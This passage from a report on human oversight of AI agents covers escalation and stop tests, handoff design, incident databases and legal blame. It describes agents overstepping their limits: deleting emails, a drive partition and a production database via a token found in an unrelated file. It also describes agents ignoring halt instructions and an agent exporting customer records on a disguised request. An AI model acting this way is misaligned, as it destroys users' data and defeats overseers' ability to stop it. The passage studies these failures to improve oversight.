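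Vague requests cause a related problem. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, most of them deliberately unclear. Some referred to "the old one" when several items fitted that description. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. These rates are far higher than ordinary use would produce. Signs that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely made the agents less likely to act, which suggests that they do not reliably become more careful as the stakes rise.

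An agent can also have all the information it needs and still lack permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents exceed their authority, using 286 tasks. In one, a user asks for advice on which emails to delete and the agent deletes some itself. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate was 14.0% when the agent had consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it had not.

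That difference does not prove that asking prevents overreach, since agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often on easier tasks. The simulated user also refused every request to exceed the agent's authority. Real people are less strict, as Yan's experiment showed, so a correct escalation may not protect them if they give a bad answer.

Users also differ in which questions they find needless. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) scores shopping agents against the point where people want an agent to stop and ask, counting both excessive caution and overreach. People wanted more caution when the evidence for a purchase was weak and the seller claimed that stock was running out, which a fixed spending limit would not take into account.

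### Simulated users are too helpful

Most escalation benchmarks use an AI model in place of the person, because people are slow and expensive. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this substitution matters in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their agents planned deliveries, staffing and similar work while a user knew facts missing from the records, such as that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. The researchers ran the same agent on 22 tasks with 19 real people and with an ordinary simulated user.

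| | Simulated user | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| First plan could not work | 48.5% | 32.9% |
| Final plan could not work | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 7% | 43% |

The last row shows the clearest difference. Real people often said only that a plan was wrong, while the simulated user nearly always explained why. An agent tested only with the simulated user could learn to submit a guess and wait for the correction, which would work less well with a busy person. The differences in the other rows are less certain. The final-plan figures come from only four failures in 66 runs and six in 79, and even the gap in first plans could be due to chance.

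The researchers then built a simulated user that behaved more like the participants and withheld the correcting fact in 48% of such replies. But the participants were not experts in delivery or staffing, and they worked from notes the researchers gave them. An experienced dispatcher might explain more, or might forget to mention something that seems obvious.

With the improved simulation, the researchers tested four recent models on 43 tasks. The tests included decoy facts that sounded important but did not change the best plan. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the decoys, so they did only slightly better than an agent that asks at random. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but 58% of its first plans could not work. On the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts it needed.

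Collaborative Gym, an earlier benchmark, also used both real and simulated users. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, working with an agent improved results for both, but communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real people. Testers can use simulated users to compare many versions of an agent cheaply, then check the best ones with people.

### What happens after someone presses stop

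A stop test should measure how long the agent takes to halt and what state it leaves behind. The halting time runs from the person's stop instruction to the agent's last effect on anything outside the conversation. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, warns that a command can keep running after the agent's software has discarded the reply that started it. The agent software that Joshi built also failed a checklist item on whether a stop takes effect everywhere. Testers should therefore take the time of the last effect from the files, the database or the receiving server, not from a message on the screen.

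The delay depends partly on whether the stop is a request to the model or a control that the surrounding software enforces. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a harmless server check and told them to halt after their first or second command. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, failed to stop in all 40 runs and carried out about 2.5 more commands on average. They acknowledged the instruction every time it appeared as a message in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it appeared in a command's output.

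Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs under the same conditions, so the result depends on the model. All of these models are old, and current ones may comply more often. Munirathinam also tested software that ended the agent's run as soon as the halt instruction appeared. It worked in all 120 runs across six models, whereas agents left to stop on their own did so in 23% of runs on the same task. The design almost guarantees that success, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model's compliance. Such software prevents the next command but may not end one already running.

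The state left behind can matter more than the delay. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and a programmer stops it after 6,000. Testers should check whether:

- anyone can tell which records have moved
- the shop still works with records in two places
- restarting the job would copy some records twice
- any background process or helper agent is still running
- the log has survived

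The result of stopping an agent depends on where in the system someone halts it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, lists several places, down to the power supply. Cutting the power stops the equipment but may corrupt the logs, and no stop reverses effects that have already reached other systems. The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". To check this, testers have to stop an agent in the middle of tasks, such as halfway through a transfer, as well as between them.

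### When watching is too slow

Takeover times and stopping times together show whether a person can prevent a particular kind of harm by watching. Suppose a programmer needs eight seconds to notice a bad command in the log and nine to understand it, and the stop then takes three seconds to work. That makes 20 seconds in total. If each action proceeds at a steady rate, this is how much of it will be complete when the agent halts:

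| Action | Duration | Share complete when the agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the table of customer orders | 5 seconds | 100% |
| Copying private files to an outside server | 60 seconds | 33% |
| Moving a live database | 10 minutes | 3% |

The programmer cannot prevent the deletion by watching, however conscientious they are. Training them to react twice as fast would not help, because they would still need more than five seconds. If stopping the command took three seconds, they would have only two seconds to notice and understand it.

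Only controls that don't depend on a quick reaction can protect the table. The programmer could approve the command before it runs, or the shop could keep a backup from which to restore the table. Approval gives people time to think but doesn't ensure that they use it, as the low refusal rate among Anthropic's paid testers showed. A backup works even if nobody was paying attention, as long as the agent can't delete it too.

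Watching can limit the damage from the slower actions, but it may not be enough. A third of the private files will already have left, and nobody can get them back. Stopping the database move after 3% may leave the shop with records in two places, so it could be safer to let the move finish and then reverse it.

The 20 seconds is also the time that one attentive programmer needs. The long tail in driving experiments suggests that the slowest tenth of programmers might need more than a minute, in which case they would not save any of the files. Designers should therefore compare the duration of an action with the response times of slow responders, measured while they have other work to do.

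### Do the important facts arrive?

A person who takes over from an agent can act well only if they know what the agent knew. Testers can measure this by planting facts that the person will need and checking whether the person learns them. In the voucher task, testers might arrange for the agent to switch off a failing refund test, try a repair that breaks the tax calculation, learn that discounts apply before tax, and leave a background job running. They would then force a handoff and record whether each fact appears in the agent's message, whether the programmer can state it after reading the message, and whether the programmer acts on it.

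Suppose testers run 20 handoffs with four planted facts each, or 80 facts in total.

| Stage | Facts that got this far |
|---|---|
| Planted | 80 |
| Included in the agent's message | 64 |
| Stated correctly by the programmer | 48 |
| Used in the programmer's work | 40 |

Half of the facts were lost. The agent left 16 out of its message, and the programmer missed another 16 that were in it, perhaps because the message was too long. A better template for the message could recover at most the 16 that the agent left out. Testers should also count false statements in the message, since an agent that wrongly reports that a test passed may do more harm than one that doesn't mention the test.

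Hospitals have tested a structured message for handoffs between people. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014, Starmer and colleagues introduced a programme called I-PASS for shift changes among trainee doctors at nine hospitals. The name is a reminder of the five parts of each handoff:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is
- Patient summary: what has happened and what the plan is
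- Action list: what remains to be done, and by whom
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries from care by 30% after the programme began. Handoffs did not take noticeably longer. The study compared periods before and after the change without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. The hospitals also trained and observed the doctors, so the checklist alone might achieve less.

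Nearly every part has a counterpart in an agent's work. The message could open with how urgent the problem is and whether anything is still running, then cover what the agent has done, what remains and what might fail next. The last part is the hardest to copy because it requires effort from the person receiving the work. A programmer could describe their understanding of the current state in one line, and the software could compare it with the log. Testers would need to check whether people did this properly or soon began typing anything just to continue.

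Handing work back to the agent can fail in the same way. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents whose users add to, revise or withdraw a request partway through. Even capable agents often continued on the old assumptions or failed to reconcile the new request with what they had already done. A programmer who fixes the tax calculation and then tells the agent to carry on should therefore check that it has registered the change. The programmer can do this easily by asking the agent to restate the task and the current state before its next action, although the agent may restate them correctly and still not act accordingly.

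## What incident records show about failed handoffs

Testers who plan a handoff choose how the agent will fail, so they can miss kinds of failure they didn't think of. Public databases of AI incidents include unplanned failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, to classify what goes wrong between people and agents.

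The databases held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers looked for records that involved a known agent product, had an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked the press reports behind each one and kept 695 incidents. They dropped the other 255 because the system was not an agent, had caused no real failure, or had failed in a way that did not involve the people using or encountering it.

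They also checked 280 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the other records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total. All 23 fit the existing categories, so the categories are more reliable than the counts.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes, and an incident could have more than one. In the 453 incidents they classed as low-autonomy, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent led the work while people delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers coded 139 incidents separately and mostly agreed.

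The definition of an agent in these records is broad. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots or voice assistants, so the high-autonomy incidents are a better guide to agents that run commands or send messages.

### Four ways that recovery fails

Four of the 12 modes concern what happens after an error.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected people or later actions | 114 | 38 | 152 |
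| The failure was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over the task, and failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| The people affected could not undo or correct the harm | 22 | 20 | 42 |

Errors that nobody noticed resemble the silent defects in code review experiments. An agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let others in. More than 170 applications went live with the fault, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users.

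Lack of time was mostly a problem in high-autonomy incidents. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by wording the request like routine administration. The agent did not have to ask for approval, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. However, the split of 54 to 6 follows partly from the definitions. A person who takes part at every step usually has a chance to object, so few low-autonomy incidents could fall into this category.

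When attempts to stop an agent failed, people often had to regain control another way. Staff at an Australian telecommunications company tried to stop a bot that was mistakenly sending out technicians, but it kept sending them. In Germany, a man could not use his phone to stop an Alexa speaker playing loud music at 2 am. The music stopped only when police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker.

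Some agents acted in ways that removed the usual means of undoing the action. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Other actions harmed people other than the user. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

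PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage their bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates its accident to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described it a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a login credential did not match.
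2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token, which works as a key to Railway's systems, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway one command. Railway asked for no confirmation, and nine seconds later the live database and its backups were gone.

Crane did not know that the token could delete data. The post does not mention whether anyone was watching the agent or whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. A person watching would have had almost no chance of stopping the deletion, for the same reason the programmer in the time-budget example could not save the table of orders. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion was already complete.

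For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, rental companies had no record of the drivers who were arriving to collect cars.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reported that the company had since recovered all the data, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could cancel them, but deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

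Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab said that tokens with narrower powers existed, but conceded that the setup process did not make it obvious which to choose.

Records based on the first few days of an incident can easily miss a recovery. Railway got PocketOS's data back, but the summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports "significant data loss". Wang and colleagues cite the case as an example of an action that removed what people needed to reverse it, without mentioning the recovery.

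Press coverage also emphasized the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be right, but an explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence than a log of what the agent read and did before the deletion.

### Four messages that did not stop OpenClaw

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had much more time to react. In February 2026 Yue was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue then let it check a real inbox, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until told.

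The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The agent began deleting emails because, according to Yue (quoted in Willison, 2026), the instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

Yue could see the commands on a phone as the agent ran them. A screenshot described by Willison shows that Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to its host computer and end the process there.

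OpenClaw's code suggests why Yue's messages failed. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the software previously halted a run only if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched, but the single word "stop" would probably have worked.

The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026), published within days of Yue's posts, also list "do not do that" as an addition. The notes do not mention Yue, but these are the three phrases in the screenshot.

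A longer list of stop phrases helps only people who use one of them. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, other messages sent during a run steer it by default rather than stop it, and background processes need a separate command to end them. OpenClaw's list no longer includes "wait", which is a natural thing to type in a panic.

Unless the agent also emptied the trash, Yue could probably have recovered most of the more than 200 emails that Wang and colleagues describe as "irreversibly deleted". The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, and Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says that Gmail keeps deleted messages there for 30 days.

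### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed approval this time.

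Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said the outage had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

Both accounts may be largely right. The engineer's access made the deletion possible, and Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon is also right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage by hand, but that person would have had to decide to do it and might have reconsidered.

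It is less clear whether Kiro bypassed a rule. Wang and colleagues write that it inherited the engineer's access and so got around a required two-person sign-off. But Amazon says the safeguards it added afterwards include mandatory peer review for production access (access to live systems). The earlier sign-off may have been only a custom, or a rule that didn't cover this role, and in either case Kiro would have had no rule to bypass.

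The accounts also conflict over whether this was the second such outage. The newspaper reported an earlier one, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Wang and colleagues describe the Kiro outage as at least the second such disruption, without mentioning the dispute.

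Neither account contains much detail about the oversight. The engineer apparently did not know how much access the role gave. They may have approved the deletion, switched off the prompts or never seen a prompt, and neither account describes anyone trying to stop Kiro. Amazon restored the service, but it took 13 hours. Wang and colleagues classify the case as an example of authority spreading beyond its original purpose, not of failed recovery.

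### Why the counts are not rates

Incident databases mostly record the failures that overseers missed, because when an overseer stops an agent from deleting a database, there is usually nothing to report. Ten recorded deletions could mean that overseers caught 990 of 1,000 attempts, or none of ten. Incident databases also don't count the tasks that agents completed safely, so nobody can use them to calculate how often agents fail.

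Publicity affects which misses enter the databases. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue's post had almost 10 million views, no doubt partly because Yue works on AI safety at Meta. An accountant who lost the same emails would probably not appear in any database. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and English-language journalism. Only six of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title appeared in both databases.

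The count of unnoticed errors is especially incomplete, because an error enters a database only after someone has noticed it. Another collection gives a very different impression of how often people notice. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the reports where it was known whether users noticed the harm immediately, 83% had. Most of these reports were GitHub issues, which people can file only after noticing a problem.

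Timing also complicates comparisons between low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents. The 695 incidents cover 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones happened towards the end of that period. Differences between the two groups may therefore come from newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

### What a useful report would record

According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result or who was harmed. Even the accounts of three well-publicised cases leave much of this unknown.

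| What to record | PocketOS | OpenClaw inbox | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last instruction before the harm | A routine task in a test environment | Suggest deletions, then wait | Resolve an issue |
| Agent's actions between the instruction and the harm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Approval step before the harmful action | None at Railway, unknown in Cursor | Only a written instruction, which the software lost | Unknown |
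| First attempt to stop the agent | None possible in time | 6:01 pm | Unknown |
| Agent's last harmful effect | Nine seconds after the deletion began | Unknown | Unknown |
| What people recovered | All the data | Unknown | The service, after 13 hours |
| Who suffered the harm | Rental companies and their customers | Yue | Users of one service in one region |

A report should also include the exact words of any stop instruction and where the person sent it. Without Yue's screenshot, nobody could have compared the messages with OpenClaw's list. The report should list the access the agent had beside the access it needed, which would have exposed the main fault at PocketOS in one line. If there was an approval prompt, the report should include what it showed and how long the person took to answer.

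Each fact also needs a source and a date, so readers can tell a log from a person's recollection, a company's defence or an agent's explanation. Someone should update the entry when people recover data or dispute the first account. Reports of near misses would add some of the missing cases in which people stopped a harmful action, but calculating a rate would still require the number of harmful actions agents attempted.

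### Does the configuration matter more than the model?

Wang and colleagues argue that the form a failure takes depends less on the model's competence than on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether a human is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the effect.

The PocketOS and OpenClaw cases partly support them. Three changes could have helped without a better model. If Crane's token had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the command. If the 48-hour delay had applied to software, Crane could have reversed the deletion in minutes. If OpenClaw had recognised "Do not do that", Yue could have stopped it about two minutes before the last message.

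But a better model might also have prevented the PocketOS deletion by asking Crane about the mismatched credential. Companies have reason to work on both the model and the configuration, since the model affects how often mistakes happen and the configuration seems to determine how much damage they can do.

The 695 incidents cannot show whether autonomy or model competence matters more. The researchers coded autonomy but not competence, and every incident is a failure, so there are no successful deployments to compare. They state that the same model can fail differently on the same task under different configurations, but they leave testing this to future work.

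Zhong and colleagues did code both kinds of cause. The harness, the software that surrounds the model and carries out its commands, contributed to 218 of their 290 reports, and the model contributed to 168, so at least 96 reports involved both. The larger figure for the harness only weakly supports Wang and colleagues, because GitHub issues are where people report faults in software. In addition, 132 of the reports describe a possible attack or a weakness rather than confirmed harm, and many of those probably concern guardrails.

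Their finer categories are more useful. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that a better model might have followed. In 28, compaction had removed the instruction from the model's context, as in Yue's case, so even a better model could not have followed it.

Yue's later messages are harder to classify because the screenshot does not show whether the software passed them to the model while it was working or held them in a queue. The model did not follow three clear orders if it received them then, but it could not have followed them if they were queued. The case therefore does not show how much the model contributed to the failure.

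Experiments can separate the effects of the model from those of the software around it better than incident records can. Munirathinam's halt tests varied both, and both made a large difference.

Zhong and colleagues tested another change to the configuration, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the filesystem held the changes in the other three for the user to review. They chose tasks that suited their system. The filesystem protects only files on the user's own machine, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was on Railway's servers.

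Several companies had set parts of the configuration at PocketOS. PocketOS stored the token where the agent could find it, Railway decided what the token could do and how quickly deletions took effect, and Cursor supplied the agent's approval controls. Blaming the configuration therefore does not establish which of them was responsible for the outage.

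## Who is responsible when control is shared

Someone who asks which company was responsible for the PocketOS outage may want to know whose job it was to prevent the deletion, whose actions led to it, who deserves criticism or who must pay. These questions can have different answers, even in a small handoff.

Suppose the online shop's coding agent has fixed the voucher bug. On Friday evening it requests permission from the engineer on call to "remove expired voucher records" as cleanup, and the engineer approves. The prompt does not mention that some of those records also list refunds the shop still owes. Months earlier, a manager had given the agent access to the live database despite a colleague's warning.

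| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Who has it here |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | A job or rule requires someone to prevent or correct the harm | The engineer on call |
| Causal contribution | Someone's action helped to bring the harm about | The agent, the engineer, the manager and the prompt's designer |
| Blame | Someone deserves criticism because they could and should have acted differently | Mostly the manager, who ignored the warning |
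| Legal liability | The law can make someone pay, or punish them | Probably the shop, which still owes the refunds |

Legal liability can also differ greatly from a person's share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under the American rule of joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Under proportionate liability, that defendant would owe only $1,000.

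### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system. After an accident, the nearest person takes the blame for something they barely controlled.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Yet a clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down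 the reactor.

Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the plane stalled. At very steep angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

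Elish traces the problem partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the takeover goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

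Elish accepts that the operators made real mistakes and that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. But Elish objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers and managers.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, faulty software caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already spent months on the accidents when they became public. Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, and studied public blame rather than court judgments, so they don't show how often operators are treated unfairly.

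*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives reasons to put a person in charge anyway. An AI system has no legal personality, can't compensate a victim and has no reason to fear punishment. A person can answer for a decision and can also show care. In one example, a teacher learns that a failing student has problems at home, such as having to look after siblings, and extends a deadline.

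These are good reasons to name somebody, but they don't favour naming the person nearest the machine. Redress requires someone with money, usually a company, and care requires someone who understands the case and can change the decision. The engineer on call at the shop did not know about the refunds and probably can't pay them, so blaming the engineer does little for the customers.

### The safety driver in Tempe

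On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

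- About 6 seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down towards a phone.
- At 5.6 seconds, the system detected Herzberg, but it never recognised a pedestrian or predicted where Herzberg was going.
- At 1.2 seconds, the system determined that a crash was imminent. Its design ruled out emergency braking at that point and relied on the operator.
- At about 1 second, Vasquez looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, Vasquez began to steer.

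Judging by the takeover experiments, a warning at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late. But an operator who was watching the road would not have needed one. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause.

The agency also found that failings at Uber contributed to the crash. The company had assessed risks poorly and had no adequate measures against operator complacency. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked their behavior, although it had the means to. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests without fully replacing it.

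Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes that Uber had quickly reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family.

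The NTSB reported that Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone. The defence said that Vasquez was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat. It also argued that Uber should share the blame for putting only one person in the car. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury ruled on either point. The NTSB's findings don't settle who was to blame either, because the agency investigates causes and does not assign fault.

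Elish, writing before the charges, discussed Tempe as a possible moral crumple zone. The description partly fits because prosecutors charged only Vasquez, the person in the car. But Vasquez had more control than the pilots of Flight 447, who struggled with confusing instruments. The car's steering and brakes worked, and the hazard was on the road ahead. The crash also came about 19 minutes into the trip, within Bainbridge's half-hour limit for keeping watch.

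### The divided verdict against Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. McGee dropped a phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

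In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the verdict against Tesla included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant, make up 82% of the total, so Tesla's share of the fault is a poor guide to the amount it was ordered to pay.

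The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have filed a brief supporting Tesla. Benavides' estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

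Both sides can accept that McGee looked away, but they disagree about whether the manufacturer shares responsibility for what the driver did. A customer who lost a database could make a similar argument against a company that had advertised its agent as safe to leave alone. But one verdict about a car, still under appeal, is weak evidence of how courts would treat software.

The two cases also don't show that the law has become more lenient toward human overseers, because they involved people in different roles and raised different legal questions. Vasquez was an employee whose job was to watch the road, and prosecutors had to decide whether Vasquez had committed a crime. McGee was a customer, and the jury had to decide how much of the fault was Tesla's.

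### How people divide the blame

Experiments can show how ordinary people assign blame when the facts stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three.

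At first, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three people who gave identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript then did different things with the AI's share:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
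| Participant C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in proportion to one another. Participant C reduced the deployer's share and gave more to the victim and the user.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the user or the victim. That count includes people like Participant B, who had only scaled up their first answer. If we count only people who gave the user or victim more than a proportional share, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The user received extra blame in 16 of those 26 cases, about 17% of the 95.

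The stricter figure gives Elish's argument modest support. Some people blamed the user more heavily after the AI was removed from the list, but most did not. The experiment had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes may have come from people reconsidering their answers.

Participants' judgments also broadly followed what each party should and could have done. Nguyen and colleagues compared parties who had unintentionally contributed to the harm, and asked whether each had an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other party in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if the shares of fault were shuffled at random.

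Two other experiments seem to disagree about whether people blame the human or the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a person more responsible for a morally bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at 67.9 on average compared with 38.1 for the user.

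Both results can be true because the experiments made different comparisons. A person may get more blame for working with an AI than for working with a colleague, and still get less blame than the AI. The user in the bank story wasn't assigned to monitor the AI, so the story is weak evidence of how people would judge an overseer.

How responsible overseers feel can depend on how much choice they have. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI left one, two, four or all six available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject every action. In the final emergency, the drone crashed no matter what they chose.

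People whom the AI left with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people left with two, four or six. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those last three groups. The one-action group also made the most accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies, because the AI always left the right action available. An approval prompt is similar to the one-action screen, since the overseer can only accept or refuse the agent's proposal.

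Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, which look like decisions but can't improve the outcome. Adding buttons that offer only pseudo-choices could make overseers feel responsible for harm they had no power to prevent. The experiment measured how volunteers felt after a simulated crash, so it does not show whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully.

### What the EU AI Act requires

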